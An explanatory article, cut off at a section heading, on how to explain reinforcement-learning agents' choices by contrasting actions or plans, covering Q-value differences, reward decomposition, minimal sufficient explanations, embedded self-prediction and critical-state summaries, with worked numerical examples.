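# Contrastive and temporal explanations of reinforcement learning policies

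## Questions put to a trained agent, and the quantities that could answer them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated patient, and occasionally receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The result is usually a large neural network, and nobody can read the agent's reasons directly from it.

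Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make trained agents intelligible to the people who build or depend on them. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of classifying them. The survey sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole behaviour, one recorded stretch of it, or a single action.

Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent differs from explaining an image classifier. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that a classifier treats each input separately, so an explanation need only cover that input's features. An agent's next situation depends on its last action, and the reward may arrive many actions later. Much of the reason for an action is therefore in what follows it. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that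 most affect the output, does not show those later results.

### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as where the agent is and what is around it) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can specify a single action for each state or a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action.

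Most agents count a late reward for less than an early one. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. Since neither the environment nor the policy need be predictable, the useful quantity is an expectation, an average over possible futures weighted by how probable they are. Two such expectations recur throughout the field:

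$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\;\middle|\;s,\,a,\text{ then }\pi\right]$$

$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward $n$ steps from now, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in $s$. The first, the Q-value, is the expected sum of discounted future rewards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The second, the state value, is the same expected sum when the policy also chooses the action in $s$. If the policy always takes the same action in $s$, the state value equals that action's Q-value.

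Q-values are useful for explanation because they also cover actions the agent did not take. Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), compute a Q-value for every available action and choose the action with the highest value. In others, a critic estimates values during training while a separate network chooses the actions, so the choices depend less directly on the values.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what these numbers leave out. A drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up, so the drone flies down.

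The gap of 0.26 between the Q-values determines which route the drone takes, but little else can be learned from it. Both routes yield 4 points in total, but the coins start to come in at once, while the chest comes only at the end. Neither Q-value shows this difference. A value of 3.26 could equally come from an immediate reward of 3.26, or from an even chance of 8 points at the chest's distance. Each Q-value combines size, delay and probability into one number, from which they can't be recovered separately. The gap also has no natural scale. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the gap would grow to 2.6 and the drone would fly exactly as before.

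A reader who has the map can work out that discounting determines the choice, since both routes would be worth 4 without it. Given only the two Q-values, the reader could just as easily conclude that the drone chose its route to collect coins.

### Fact and foil

The question "Why did the drone fly down?" is also ambiguous. The questioner may want to know why it flew down instead of up, or why it moved instead of hovering. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". A contrastive explanation states the difference between the two.

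In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. Most of an event's many causes would make useless answers, and Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that the foil does much to determine which ones are useful. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when an equally dry country did not. The failure to build up food reserves may explain that. Lipton's difference model looks for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979, and an invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, because he had good friends at both.

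Subtracting one Q-value from another is a rough numerical version of the same idea. If both of the drone's routes ended at the same landing pad after the same number of steps, the reward for landing would add equally to both Q-values and cancel in the difference. But Lipton also notes that the difference model does not settle what to cite when there are several differences and some work in opposite directions. A reinforcement-learning agent's options usually differ in this way. For example, flying down gains the coins but loses the chest, and the subtraction gives only the net difference in value.

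*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) gives a similar account from psychology, in which every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People compare the target case with a contrast case, focus on the differences, and treat what the two share as background. For example, the war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for the atomic bombing of 1945, but it does not explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than continuing to fight by conventional means, because the two countries were at war in both cases.

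Miller's survey of this literature for computer scientists, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), applies the point to machines with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. When a user asks why a picture shows a spider instead of a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. When the user then asks why it isn't an octopus, the leg count doesn't help, and the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

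The same survey discusses Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?" as two senses of "why". Planets are round because of physics, which answers "how come?", while ball bearings are round because someone wanted them to roll, which answers "what for?". Both questions apply to an agent. The drone's inputs and its network's computation explain how it came to fly down, and the rewards it expected explain what it flew down for. Explanations built on values answer "what for?". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual justification: people's explanations of actions should mention goals in some form, and an agent's rewards can serve as a proxy for its goals.

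People seldom state the foil when they ask why. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, reportedly replied that that was where the money was. He had answered "why banks rather than other places?" when the questioner meant "why rob at all?". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how listeners infer the foil. Two hundred participants, in four groups of about fifty, read 15 short everyday scenes. One group chose what the person asking "why?" had meant. The other three groups chose what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. The inferred foil correlated most strongly with what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58).

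These predictors overlap heavily (hindsight and prior expectation correlated at 0.86), and participants picked from three prepared options about human actions, so the result applies to questions about software agents only with some caution. It does bear on the shortcut of using the agent's second-best action by Q-value as the foil when the user names none. The alternative the user thinks was possible depends on the user's own understanding of the situation, so it may well differ from that action.

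### From question to quantity

Once the foil is fixed, the next question is what to compute. The questions people ask agents require rather different computations, even when their wording is similar.

| Question | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|
| Why action $a$ and not $b$? | The difference $q_\pi(s,a)-q_\pi(s,b)$ |
| Why not my plan? | A comparison of two policies from the same state, for example $v_\pi(s)-v_{\pi_f}(s)$, where $\pi_f$ is the user's plan |
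| What if the agent had done $b$? | A replay from the same state that begins with $b$ |
| What if the situation had been different? | The policy's action in an altered state |
| When does the agent do $a$? | A description of the states in which the policy chooses $a$ |
| When will the result come? | The expected reward, or the probability of an event, at each future step |
| When did the choice matter? | The spread of the Q-values in each state |

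The difference of Q-values takes the least computation of these quantities, since an agent like DQN computes both Q-values anyway. But it can't answer a question about a plan. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. Its sample question is why the agent moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. This alternative plan, the foil, specifies what to do in a series of states, and no Q-value of the trained agent describes it.

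"What if?" covers two requests. Someone who asks what would have happened if the drone had flown up wants a rollout, a simulated run of a policy from a chosen state, with the first action changed. This takes much the same computation as answering "why not up?", but the answer gives the outcome, whereas a contrastive explanation gives the difference. Someone else may want to know what would have had to be different for the drone to fly up. Moving the chest one step nearer would raise the value of flying up to 3.43, which is still too low, and moving it two steps nearer would raise it to 3.61, which exceeds the value of going for the coins. These figures assume that the drone has learned to value the altered maps correctly. Both kinds of answer are counterfactual explanations. Saulières uses the term for the search for a change to the input that would change the agent's choice, and notes that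 such methods are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

### What "when" can mean

A "when" question, such as "When will you do X?", may be about the situations in which the agent does X. The answer then describes part of the policy.

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, enabled robots to answer human co-workers' questions about their behavior, such as when they do X. The algorithms work on controllers written as conditional logic and on those learned by reinforcement learning. A set of yes-or-no classifiers first turns each raw state into statements a person can understand, such as "next to a wall". The system then searches for combinations of these statements that tend to occur with X and describes them in words. Van der Waa and colleagues object that the list of combinations becomes unmanageable in larger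 problems, and that it only correlates states with actions, without explaining the agent's motives in terms of rewards.

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why? Why not? When?*, built a visual tool, PolicyExplainer, to answer the three questions in their title. They fit a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features of a state, to the agent's choices. For "when do you do X?" the tool shows the rules leading to the three end points labelled X that the most states reach. For "why not Y?" it finds the state most similar to the one in question in which the agent would do Y, and shows the rules for both states side by side.

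The tree reproduced the policy in at least 99% of cases in all three of their test problems: a taxi on a grid, a box-carrying robot and drug choice for HIV patients. They could fit it that closely because they had the complete list of states, which is not available for larger problems. Showing only the three most common rules keeps the answer short but leaves out rare conditions, which in a medical setting may be what the doctor wanted to know about. The "why not?" answer also has the limit that van der Waa and colleagues saw in the earlier work, since it gives the boundary between doing X and doing Y but not what the agent stands to gain on either side.

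A passenger who asks the taxi "when will we get there?" wants a number of steps. Answering requires a forecast with a separate entry for each future step or short block of steps. A rule about conditions doesn't give the number of steps, and neither does a Q-value, because it adds early and late rewards into a single sum.

"When" can also ask which moments counted. In most states of most tasks it hardly matters what the agent does, and a person reviewing a long run would like to see the exceptions. PolicyExplainer ranks states by criticality, the gap between the best action and an action picked at random:

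$$C(s)=\max_a q_\pi(s,a)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_a q_\pi(s,a)$$

where $N$ is the number of available actions. For the drone's two routes this gives 3.52 minus 3.39, or 0.13. The average hides some structure of its own. Four actions with Q-values 10, 10, 10 and −10 have a criticality of 5, and so do four actions with 10, 4, 3 and 3. In one of these states the agent must avoid a single disastrous move and may otherwise do as it likes; in the other it has to find the one good move.

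### One different action, or a different plan

The Q-value $q_\pi(s,b)$ measures the value of doing $b$ once in state $s$ and then following the agent's own policy $\pi$. But a person who asks "why not $b$?" often means a course of action longer than a single step.

Mishra and colleagues describe a case from the taxi problem in which the taxi is north of its passenger. Driving south has the highest Q-value, but the values for driving north or east are only slightly lower, because the taxi would turn round and come back after the wrong move. Each step loses 1 point and a completed trip earns 20, so the gap reflects little more than two wasted steps. A user who wanted to follow a different route throughout would learn nothing about that route from comparing these values.

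The two readings can give very different answers for the drone. In the original example they agree. Once the drone has gone one step up, carrying on to the chest is worth 3.43 and turning back for the coins 3.35, so it carries on, and 3.26 is the value of fetching the chest. Now suppose that the chest is worth 3 points instead of 4, and that the drone can reverse. After one step up, its policy sends it back down to collect the coins. The Q-value of "up" is then 3.18, which is 0.34 below that of "down" and includes no reward from the chest. The plan to fly up and fetch the chest is worth 2.44, which is 1.08 below "down". A user who asked "why not go for the chest?" and received the difference of Q-values would think the decision much closer than it was.

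van der Waa and colleagues allow the fact to be a single action, several consecutive actions or the entire policy, and they build the foil as a policy in its own right. In their pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to favour explanations of the policy over explanations of a single action. The wider foil costs more to evaluate. The trained network already holds an estimate for one step off its usual path, but to value somebody else's plan one has to run it, in the real environment or in a model of how the environment responds. If no such model exists, one has to learn it separately from the agent.

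## Comparing two actions by kind of reward

The drone in the earlier example flew down because that action's Q-value was 0.26 higher than the Q-value of flying up. If the designer records coins and treasure as separate kinds of reward, the difference splits into a gain of 3.52 in coins and a loss of 3.26 in treasure, so a reader can see that the drone traded treasure for coins. Several methods split comparisons this way, but they differ in where the parts come from and whether the agent uses them to choose actions.

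### From a sum of rewards to a sum of values

The reward can be split this way whenever it is a sum, and designers often write it as one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses the same structure to make learning easier rather than to explain the agent's choices.

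Let $r_{c,n}$ be the reward of kind $c$ that arrives $n$ steps from now, so that the whole reward at that step is $r_n=\sum_c r_{c,n}$. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \gamma^n \sum_c r_{c,n}\Big]=\sum_c \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \gamma^n r_{c,n}\Big]=\sum_c q^c_\pi(s,a)$$

Reward decomposition splits $q_\pi(s,a)$ into parts $q^c_\pi(s,a)$, one for each kind of reward $c$. Each part is the expected discounted total of that reward if the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Subtracting the parts for $b$ from the parts for $a$ gives one difference for each kind of reward, and these differences add up to $q_\pi(s,a)-q_\pi(s,b)$.

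The equation holds only if every part describes the same policy, and a natural shortcut breaks this condition. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), an earlier method for speeding up learning, trains each part as though it were a task of its own. After a step to a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate for kind $c$ towards

$$r_c+\gamma\max_{a'}q^c(s',a')$$

The maximum selects the next action that is best for that one kind of reward. The best action may differ between kinds, but the agent can take only one.

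Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. An HRA agent standing directly below a treasure kept walking into the wall beside it until the episode ended. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the episode at once, while every other action left a chance to collect gold as well, so the gold part added value to every action except the correct one. The sums were the same at the next step, so the agent never moved.

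Their own method finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total over all kinds and then moves every part towards $r_c+\gamma q^c(s',a^+)$. They proved that each part converges to its true value under the best policy if the agent stores a separate entry for each state and action and keeps trying them all. The proof does not extend to neural networks. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the network version still ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large.

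### The fewest advantages that settle the choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences a reward difference explanation (RDX). For a chosen action $a$ and a foil $b$, it contains one number for each kind of reward:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b)=q^c_\pi(s,a)-q^c_\pi(s,b)$$

A positive number is a reason for the choice, and a negative number is a reason against it. A bar chart can show all the numbers. In *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested bars for kinds of reward with people who weren't experts in the field. With ten or more kinds, though, a reader has to work out which bars matter.

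The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens the list. It starts from the total disadvantage $d$ of the chosen action, and then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

Here $C$ is the set of all kinds of reward and $|M|$ is the number of kinds in $M$. If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. Adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$ gives this set.

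The explanation also lists the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. Let $v$ be the sum of the advantages in $\mathrm{MSX}^+$ without the smallest of them. Then

$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{c\in M}(-\Delta_c)>v$$

Suppose that a delivery robot turns into a park instead of staying on the street, and that its reward has five kinds.

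| Kind of reward | Park minus street | Part of the MSX? |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | +5 | Yes |
| Safety of pedestrians | +3 | Yes |
| Battery | +1 | No |
| Damage to the goods | −4 | Yes |
| Cleaning | −2 | Yes |

The disadvantages add up to 6. Punctuality alone gives 5 and punctuality with battery gives 6, so neither exceeds the disadvantages. Punctuality with safety gives 8, so these two form $\mathrm{MSX}^+$. Without safety, the total for $\mathrm{MSX}^+$ would fall to $v=5$. Damage to the goods comes to 4, which does not exceed $v$, but damage and cleaning together come to 6, so both belong in $\mathrm{MSX}^-$. The robot turned into the park because punctuality and safety outweigh damage and cleaning, and the battery did not affect the choice.

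In this case the MSX omits one of the five reasons. It omits more when one advantage is large, and none when the choice depends on every advantage and disadvantage. If the chosen action is at least as good as the other in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. This convention is sensible, although the strict inequality in their formula would select the largest advantage.

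The MSX can also change abruptly. If the robot's estimate for cleaning were −0.9 instead of −2, the disadvantages would add up to 4.9 and punctuality alone would outweigh them. Safety and cleaning would both drop out of the explanation, though the robot's choice and the other four differences would not change. A learned estimate can easily be wrong by that much, so it is safer to show the full list alongside the short one.

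These parts have helped researchers find faults in agents. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into fuel costs, a crash penalty, a landing bonus and several "shaping" rewards, small hints the designer adds to guide learning. They found that the hints about speed and distance to the landing pad almost entirely determined the choices of agents that landed well. The crash penalty had little influence, even close to the ground.

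They also noticed that an HRA agent had large positive estimates for kinds of reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training it had produced small positive values, which later updates amplified. The error would not have been visible in the total Q-value. However, these are uses for experts, and the people looking at the bars had built the method themselves.

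Other researchers have since combined the bars with different kinds of explanation. One system that Saulières lists adds Hayes and Shah's verbal descriptions of when an agent does X.

### Features of the future

In some tasks, the reward can't be usefully split into kinds. In Tug of War, a two-player strategy game built on StarCraft II, the agent's only reward comes from winning or losing. A player who asks why the agent sent its units to the top lane wants an explanation in terms of bases and damage, but the reward has no separate component for either.

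Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, therefore ask people to name features of the future that they would understand, such as the damage that each type of unit does to each base. The agent learns to predict the discounted total of each feature, just as it would learn to predict a reward. For features $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the predictions form a list $q_F(s,a)$ whose $i$th entry is

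$$q_{F,i}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \gamma^n f_{i,n}\;\Big|\;s,\,a,\text{ then }\pi\Big]$$

A second network, the combining function $\hat C$, turns this list into the Q-value: $\hat q(s,a)=\hat C(q_F(s,a))$. The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The method is called embedded self-prediction (ESP) because the predictions are embedded in the Q-value and concern the agent's own future behaviour. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the kinds of reward and $\hat C$ adds them up.

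The embedding matters because it makes an ESP agent's Q-values depend entirely on its predictions. If a separate network predicted how much damage a base will suffer, the agent might choose its actions without using that prediction. The embedding also makes learning circular, since the predictions depend on the policy, the policy depends on the Q-values, and the Q-values depend on the predictions. Lin and colleagues proved that a tabular version still reaches the best policy if the features carry enough information and the agent waits long enough between updates to its learning targets.

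They also compared ESP with ordinary deep Q-networks over ten training runs each. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, all the agents ended up equally good. In Tug of War, ESP did at least as well as the ordinary networks, and the version with 17 features won nearly every game.

#### Sharing the credit

If $\hat C$ were a weighted sum, each feature's share of the difference between two actions would be its weight times the difference in its prediction. But a neural network can combine features in more complicated ways, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that other researchers developed for judging which inputs matter to a network. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for $b$ to the predictions for $a$ and averages how sensitive the Q-value is to each feature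 along the way:

$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\Big(q_F(s,b)+\alpha\,[q_F(s,a)-q_F(s,b)]\Big)\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the $i$th input to $\hat C$. The share of feature $i$ is $\theta_i$ times the difference in its prediction between actions $a$ and $b$, and the shares add up to $\hat q(s,a)-\hat q(s,b)$.

In a toy case, $\hat C$ multiplies two features. Action $b$ has predictions 1 and 1, so its Q-value is 1. Action $a$ has predictions 3 and 2, so its Q-value is 6. Along the straight line between the two sets of predictions, the average sensitivity is 1.5 to the first feature and 2 to the second. The first feature rises by 2, so its share of the difference is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The second rises by 1, so its share is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The shares add up to 5, the difference between the Q-values.

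Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its shares add up to the difference in this way. This check is useful but fairly weak, because different sets of shares can pass it. If the first feature changed before the second, it would raise the value from 1 to 3 and get a share of 2, leaving 3 for the second. In the opposite order, the shares would be 4 and 1, which also add up to 5. The straight line is a reasonable compromise between the two orders, but nothing in the agent's computation makes it the correct choice. The MSX then works as before, with shares in place of differences in reward.

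#### What the explanations turned up

In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and turning clockwise. The agent strongly preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have made the spin worse. The expected effect on landing was enough to explain this preference. The main engine's advantage over doing nothing was that it reduced speed. Both explanations agree with common sense.

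The failures are more informative. In Cart Pole, an agent near the right end of the track correctly pushed the cart left, and the explanation referred to the edge. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state, putting the cart near the left end. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the main reason given was now the pole's angle. The agent had evidently not learned that the left edge was dangerous, presumably because it had seldom been there in training.

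In Tug of War, an agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane from an opponent it had not met before. It had enough money to defend itself, but it added only one building and lost. It predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane with the money it saved. Further analysis showed that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training.

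The explanation was sound in the technical sense even though the decision was bad, and a person looking for faults needs such explanations. However, Lin and colleagues chose and interpreted these cases themselves, and they left tests with users for later work. They defend naming features by hand by arguing that many applications already have suitable features and that the alternative is to interpret pictures of low-level inputs. ESP cannot be added to an existing agent, because the agent has to learn in this form from the start.

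### Adding predictions to a finished controller

Operators of computer networks often have a controller that works and don't want to retrain it. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Jyothi and Narodytska (2023) leave the controller unchanged and train a separate neural network to predict the discounted total of each kind of reward. They test this method on one controller that picks the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video and another that sets how fast a sender transmits data.

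The video controller's reward has three parts: a gain for picture quality, a penalty for changes in quality, and a penalty for stalling. In two situations with very similar histories, the controller chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. LIME, a widely used method that ranks input features by their influence, produced nearly the same list of features for both situations and both actions. CrystalBox, by contrast, predicted a stalling penalty for high quality in the first situation and none in the second.

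To obtain training data, Patel and colleagues replayed recorded network conditions with the controller in charge and added up each kind of reward that followed. Some replays began with an action the controller would not have taken, so that the training data also covered foils. They then compared the trained model's predictions with the totals from held-out recordings. The alternative to using the model was to simulate the future with recordings drawn at random, or with recordings that resembled the current conditions.

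CrystalBox had the lowest error for all three kinds of reward in both applications, for actions the controller took and for actions it did not. It also took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for simulation. Its advantage in error was smaller when the video test covered all the recordings, most of which come from good connections, but the ranking stayed the same.

The method depends on rewards that arrive at every step, as they do in these applications. In a maze or a game of chess, where the reward comes at the end, the totals would vary so much between replays that the network would need far more replays. Training the predictor and the controller together did not help. In the data-sending task, giving more weight to the predictor made the controller worse without improving the predictions.

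High fidelity here means that the predictions match what happens when the controller runs. The controller doesn't use these predictions to choose its actions. If it chooses a worse action than the foil, CrystalBox may correctly predict that the foil would have done better, which tells the operator that the choice was poor but not why the controller made it. An ESP agent does use its predictions to choose actions, so they show what the choice was based on even if they turn out to be wrong.

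Operators often care mainly about an action's consequences. Patel and colleagues describe an operator who wonders why a video controller lowers the quality when conditions look good. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the stalling penalty was most often the largest difference between lowering the quality and keeping it. At weights of 25 and 10, the controller made fewer of these drops, and the stalling penalty was less often the largest difference.

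### Nearness to a reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also train extra networks beside the agent, one for each source of reward. These "influence predictors" learn from the agent's experience but don't affect its choices. For a source $c$, such as a staircase the robot might fall down, the predictor learns

$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

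Apart from the absolute value, this is the HRA update. For the staircase, the maximum corresponds to the actions that lead most quickly to a fall, so $U_c$ measures how close a fall is, not whether the agent would let it happen. If a fall gives a reward of −1 and is two moves away, the influence is 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.95. In a proper reward decomposition, the staircase part would be zero for an agent that always walks past the staircase.

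To answer "why not up?", the system simulates the agent's own route and a route that begins with the user's action. For each predictor, it takes the highest value in each state and averages these values along each route. If the two averages clearly differ, it fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "going down feels safer". Because the comparison uses averages, a long route can score low even if it briefly passes very close to the stairs.

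People often want to hear about nearby dangers, which a decomposition that lists only what will happen leaves out. But a nearby danger may not have affected the choice. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked this in a simple grid world by choosing the action with the greatest positive influence minus negative influence. This rule matched the agent's action in 72% of cases, and a classifier trained on the influences reached 76%. In states where at least one influence was strong, which made up at least a fifth of the environment, agreement was 83%. The predictors capture much of what drives the agent, but they point to a different action in about a quarter of cases.

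### When a choice matters

The Q-values of all the actions in a state also give a rough answer to the question of which moments counted. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that could give another agent only a limited number of pieces of advice. To save them for the moments when they would help most, the teacher measured the importance of a state as the spread between its best and worst actions:

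$$I(s)=\max_a q_\pi(s,a)-\min_a q_\pi(s,a)$$

If every action leads to the same value, the spread is zero and advice would be wasted. In Pac-Man, the spread rises and falls repeatedly, peaking when a wrong turn can lose the game. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the same spread to make short videos of an agent. It runs 50 games of Pac-Man, keeps the five most important states, and shows each in a 40-step clip of the surrounding play. In an experiment with 40 people, those who watched these clips picked the better of two agents more reliably than those who watched the first clips from a game or randomly chosen clips. A variant that also avoids similar scenes helped further when the two agents were close in skill.

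The spread subtracts the lowest Q-value from the highest, whereas the criticality score described earlier subtracts the average. A state with Q-values 10, 10, 10 and −10 has the same criticality score as one with 10, 4, 3 and 3, but its spread is 20 rather than 7. The spread therefore gives more weight to a single disastrous move. This suits Pac-Man, which has at most four moves, but nearly every state on a motorway would count as important, because a car can steer into a barrier at almost any moment.

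Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. They also note that the measure relies on the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may fail to mark the states that a person would most want to see. The worst action is often one the agent has hardly tried, which makes its Q-value the least reliable.

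### The designer's choice of kinds

The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward into kinds, even though the Q-value of an action depends only on the total. Suppose that the delivery robot's designer had recorded punctuality and damage to the goods as a single kind, "customer satisfaction". The difference for this kind would be 5 minus 4, or +1. Safety would still be +3, battery +1 and cleaning −2. The explanation would then be that safety outweighs cleaning, the only remaining disadvantage. It would no longer mention damage or punctuality, which was the strongest reason before. The robot would act in the same way, and both explanations would be correct.

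No calculation can show which way of splitting the reward is right. Adding any quantity to one kind of reward and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged, so there are infinitely many splits. Most would mean nothing to a person, but several may be reasonable, and a company that wants its robot to seem careful has an incentive to choose the one that makes safety look most important. Readers should therefore see how each kind of reward is defined along with the bars.

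The problem remains when the computer finds the split, because a split that helps an agent learn may not have parts that a person could name. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), for example, aimed to improve performance in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or performed worse without it.

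### Shorter time steps, smaller differences

The size of a Q-value difference also depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second commits itself for only a fiftieth of a second, after which its policy can correct a bad choice. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that the Q-values of all actions in a state approach the state value as the time step $\delta t$ shrinks:

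$$q_\pi(s,a)=v_\pi(s)+O(\delta t)$$

The term $O(\delta t)$ stands for something that shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. The proof treats the reward as a rate per second. In one step, an action earns its reward rate times $\delta t$ and moves the state by an amount proportional to $\delta t$. If the state value varies smoothly, it changes in proportion too. For two actions this gives, approximately,

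$$q_\pi(s,a)-q_\pi(s,b)\approx\delta t\,\Big[r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\nabla v_\pi(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a)-F(s,b)\big)\Big]$$

where $F(s,a)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $a$, and $\nabla v_\pi(s)$ is the rate at which the state value changes with the state. The bracket does not depend on the time step. An agent that acts 50 times a second instead of 10 therefore has differences about a fifth as large.

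If two actions differ by 0.2 at the slower rate and each estimate may be off by 0.05, the estimates still rank the actions correctly. At the faster rate the difference is 0.04, so the same errors can reverse the ranking. Tallec and colleagues found that standard methods based on Q-values performed worse or became less stable with short time steps in several simulated control tasks.

Splitting the reward does not prevent this shrinking, because each part is a Q-value for the same policy and shrinks in the same way. With exact values, all the bars would shrink together and the MSX would stay the same. With learned values, the errors need not shrink, so they make up a growing share of each bar. The spread between the best and worst actions also shrinks, so it is a poor basis for comparing agents that act at different rates.

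Comparing the full probability distributions of total reward does not solve the problem either. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the distributions for two actions also become indistinguishable, although more slowly than their averages.

To remedy this, Tallec and colleagues have the agent learn the difference divided by the time step, $(q_\pi(s,a)-v_\pi(s))/\delta t$, which approaches a stable value as the time step shrinks. An explanation could report this number as the loss per second of departing from the policy. It would be easier to estimate and compare, but it would still describe a momentary departure rather than a different plan.

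The result also assumes that small changes in state have small effects on value, which fails at some boundaries. For example, a pendulum with a weak motor can swing straight up from some positions, but from others it must first swing back and forth to gain speed. At the border between the two, a very brief push can decide which happens, so the difference in value between actions stays large however short the time step is.

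### Totals without dates

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value by kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe this split as independent of any division by time. Each part is still a discounted total over the whole future, so, like the full Q-value, it doesn't show how delayed or how likely the rewards are.

The problem is clearest when both actions bring the same kind of reward. Suppose one route reaches the four coins at the usual time and is worth 3.52. With a discount factor of 0.95, a route that reaches them one step later is worth 3.35, and so is a route that reaches them on time but has a 5% chance of yielding nothing. In both cases the explanation shows an advantage of about 0.18 in coins for the first route, so the user cannot tell whether the drone is avoiding a delay or a risk.

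## Simulating the course of action the user had in mind

One way to answer a question about a whole plan is to simulate the plan and see which rewards the agent receives, when it receives them, and what happens along the way.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. To explain this choice, we imagine that the vehicle had taken another road and look for undesirable consequences. If the trip would have taken longer, we conclude that the vehicle chose road A to save time. To apply this reasoning to a trained agent, we first have to turn "another road" into a policy that a computer can run.

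### Adding a bonus to the agent's values

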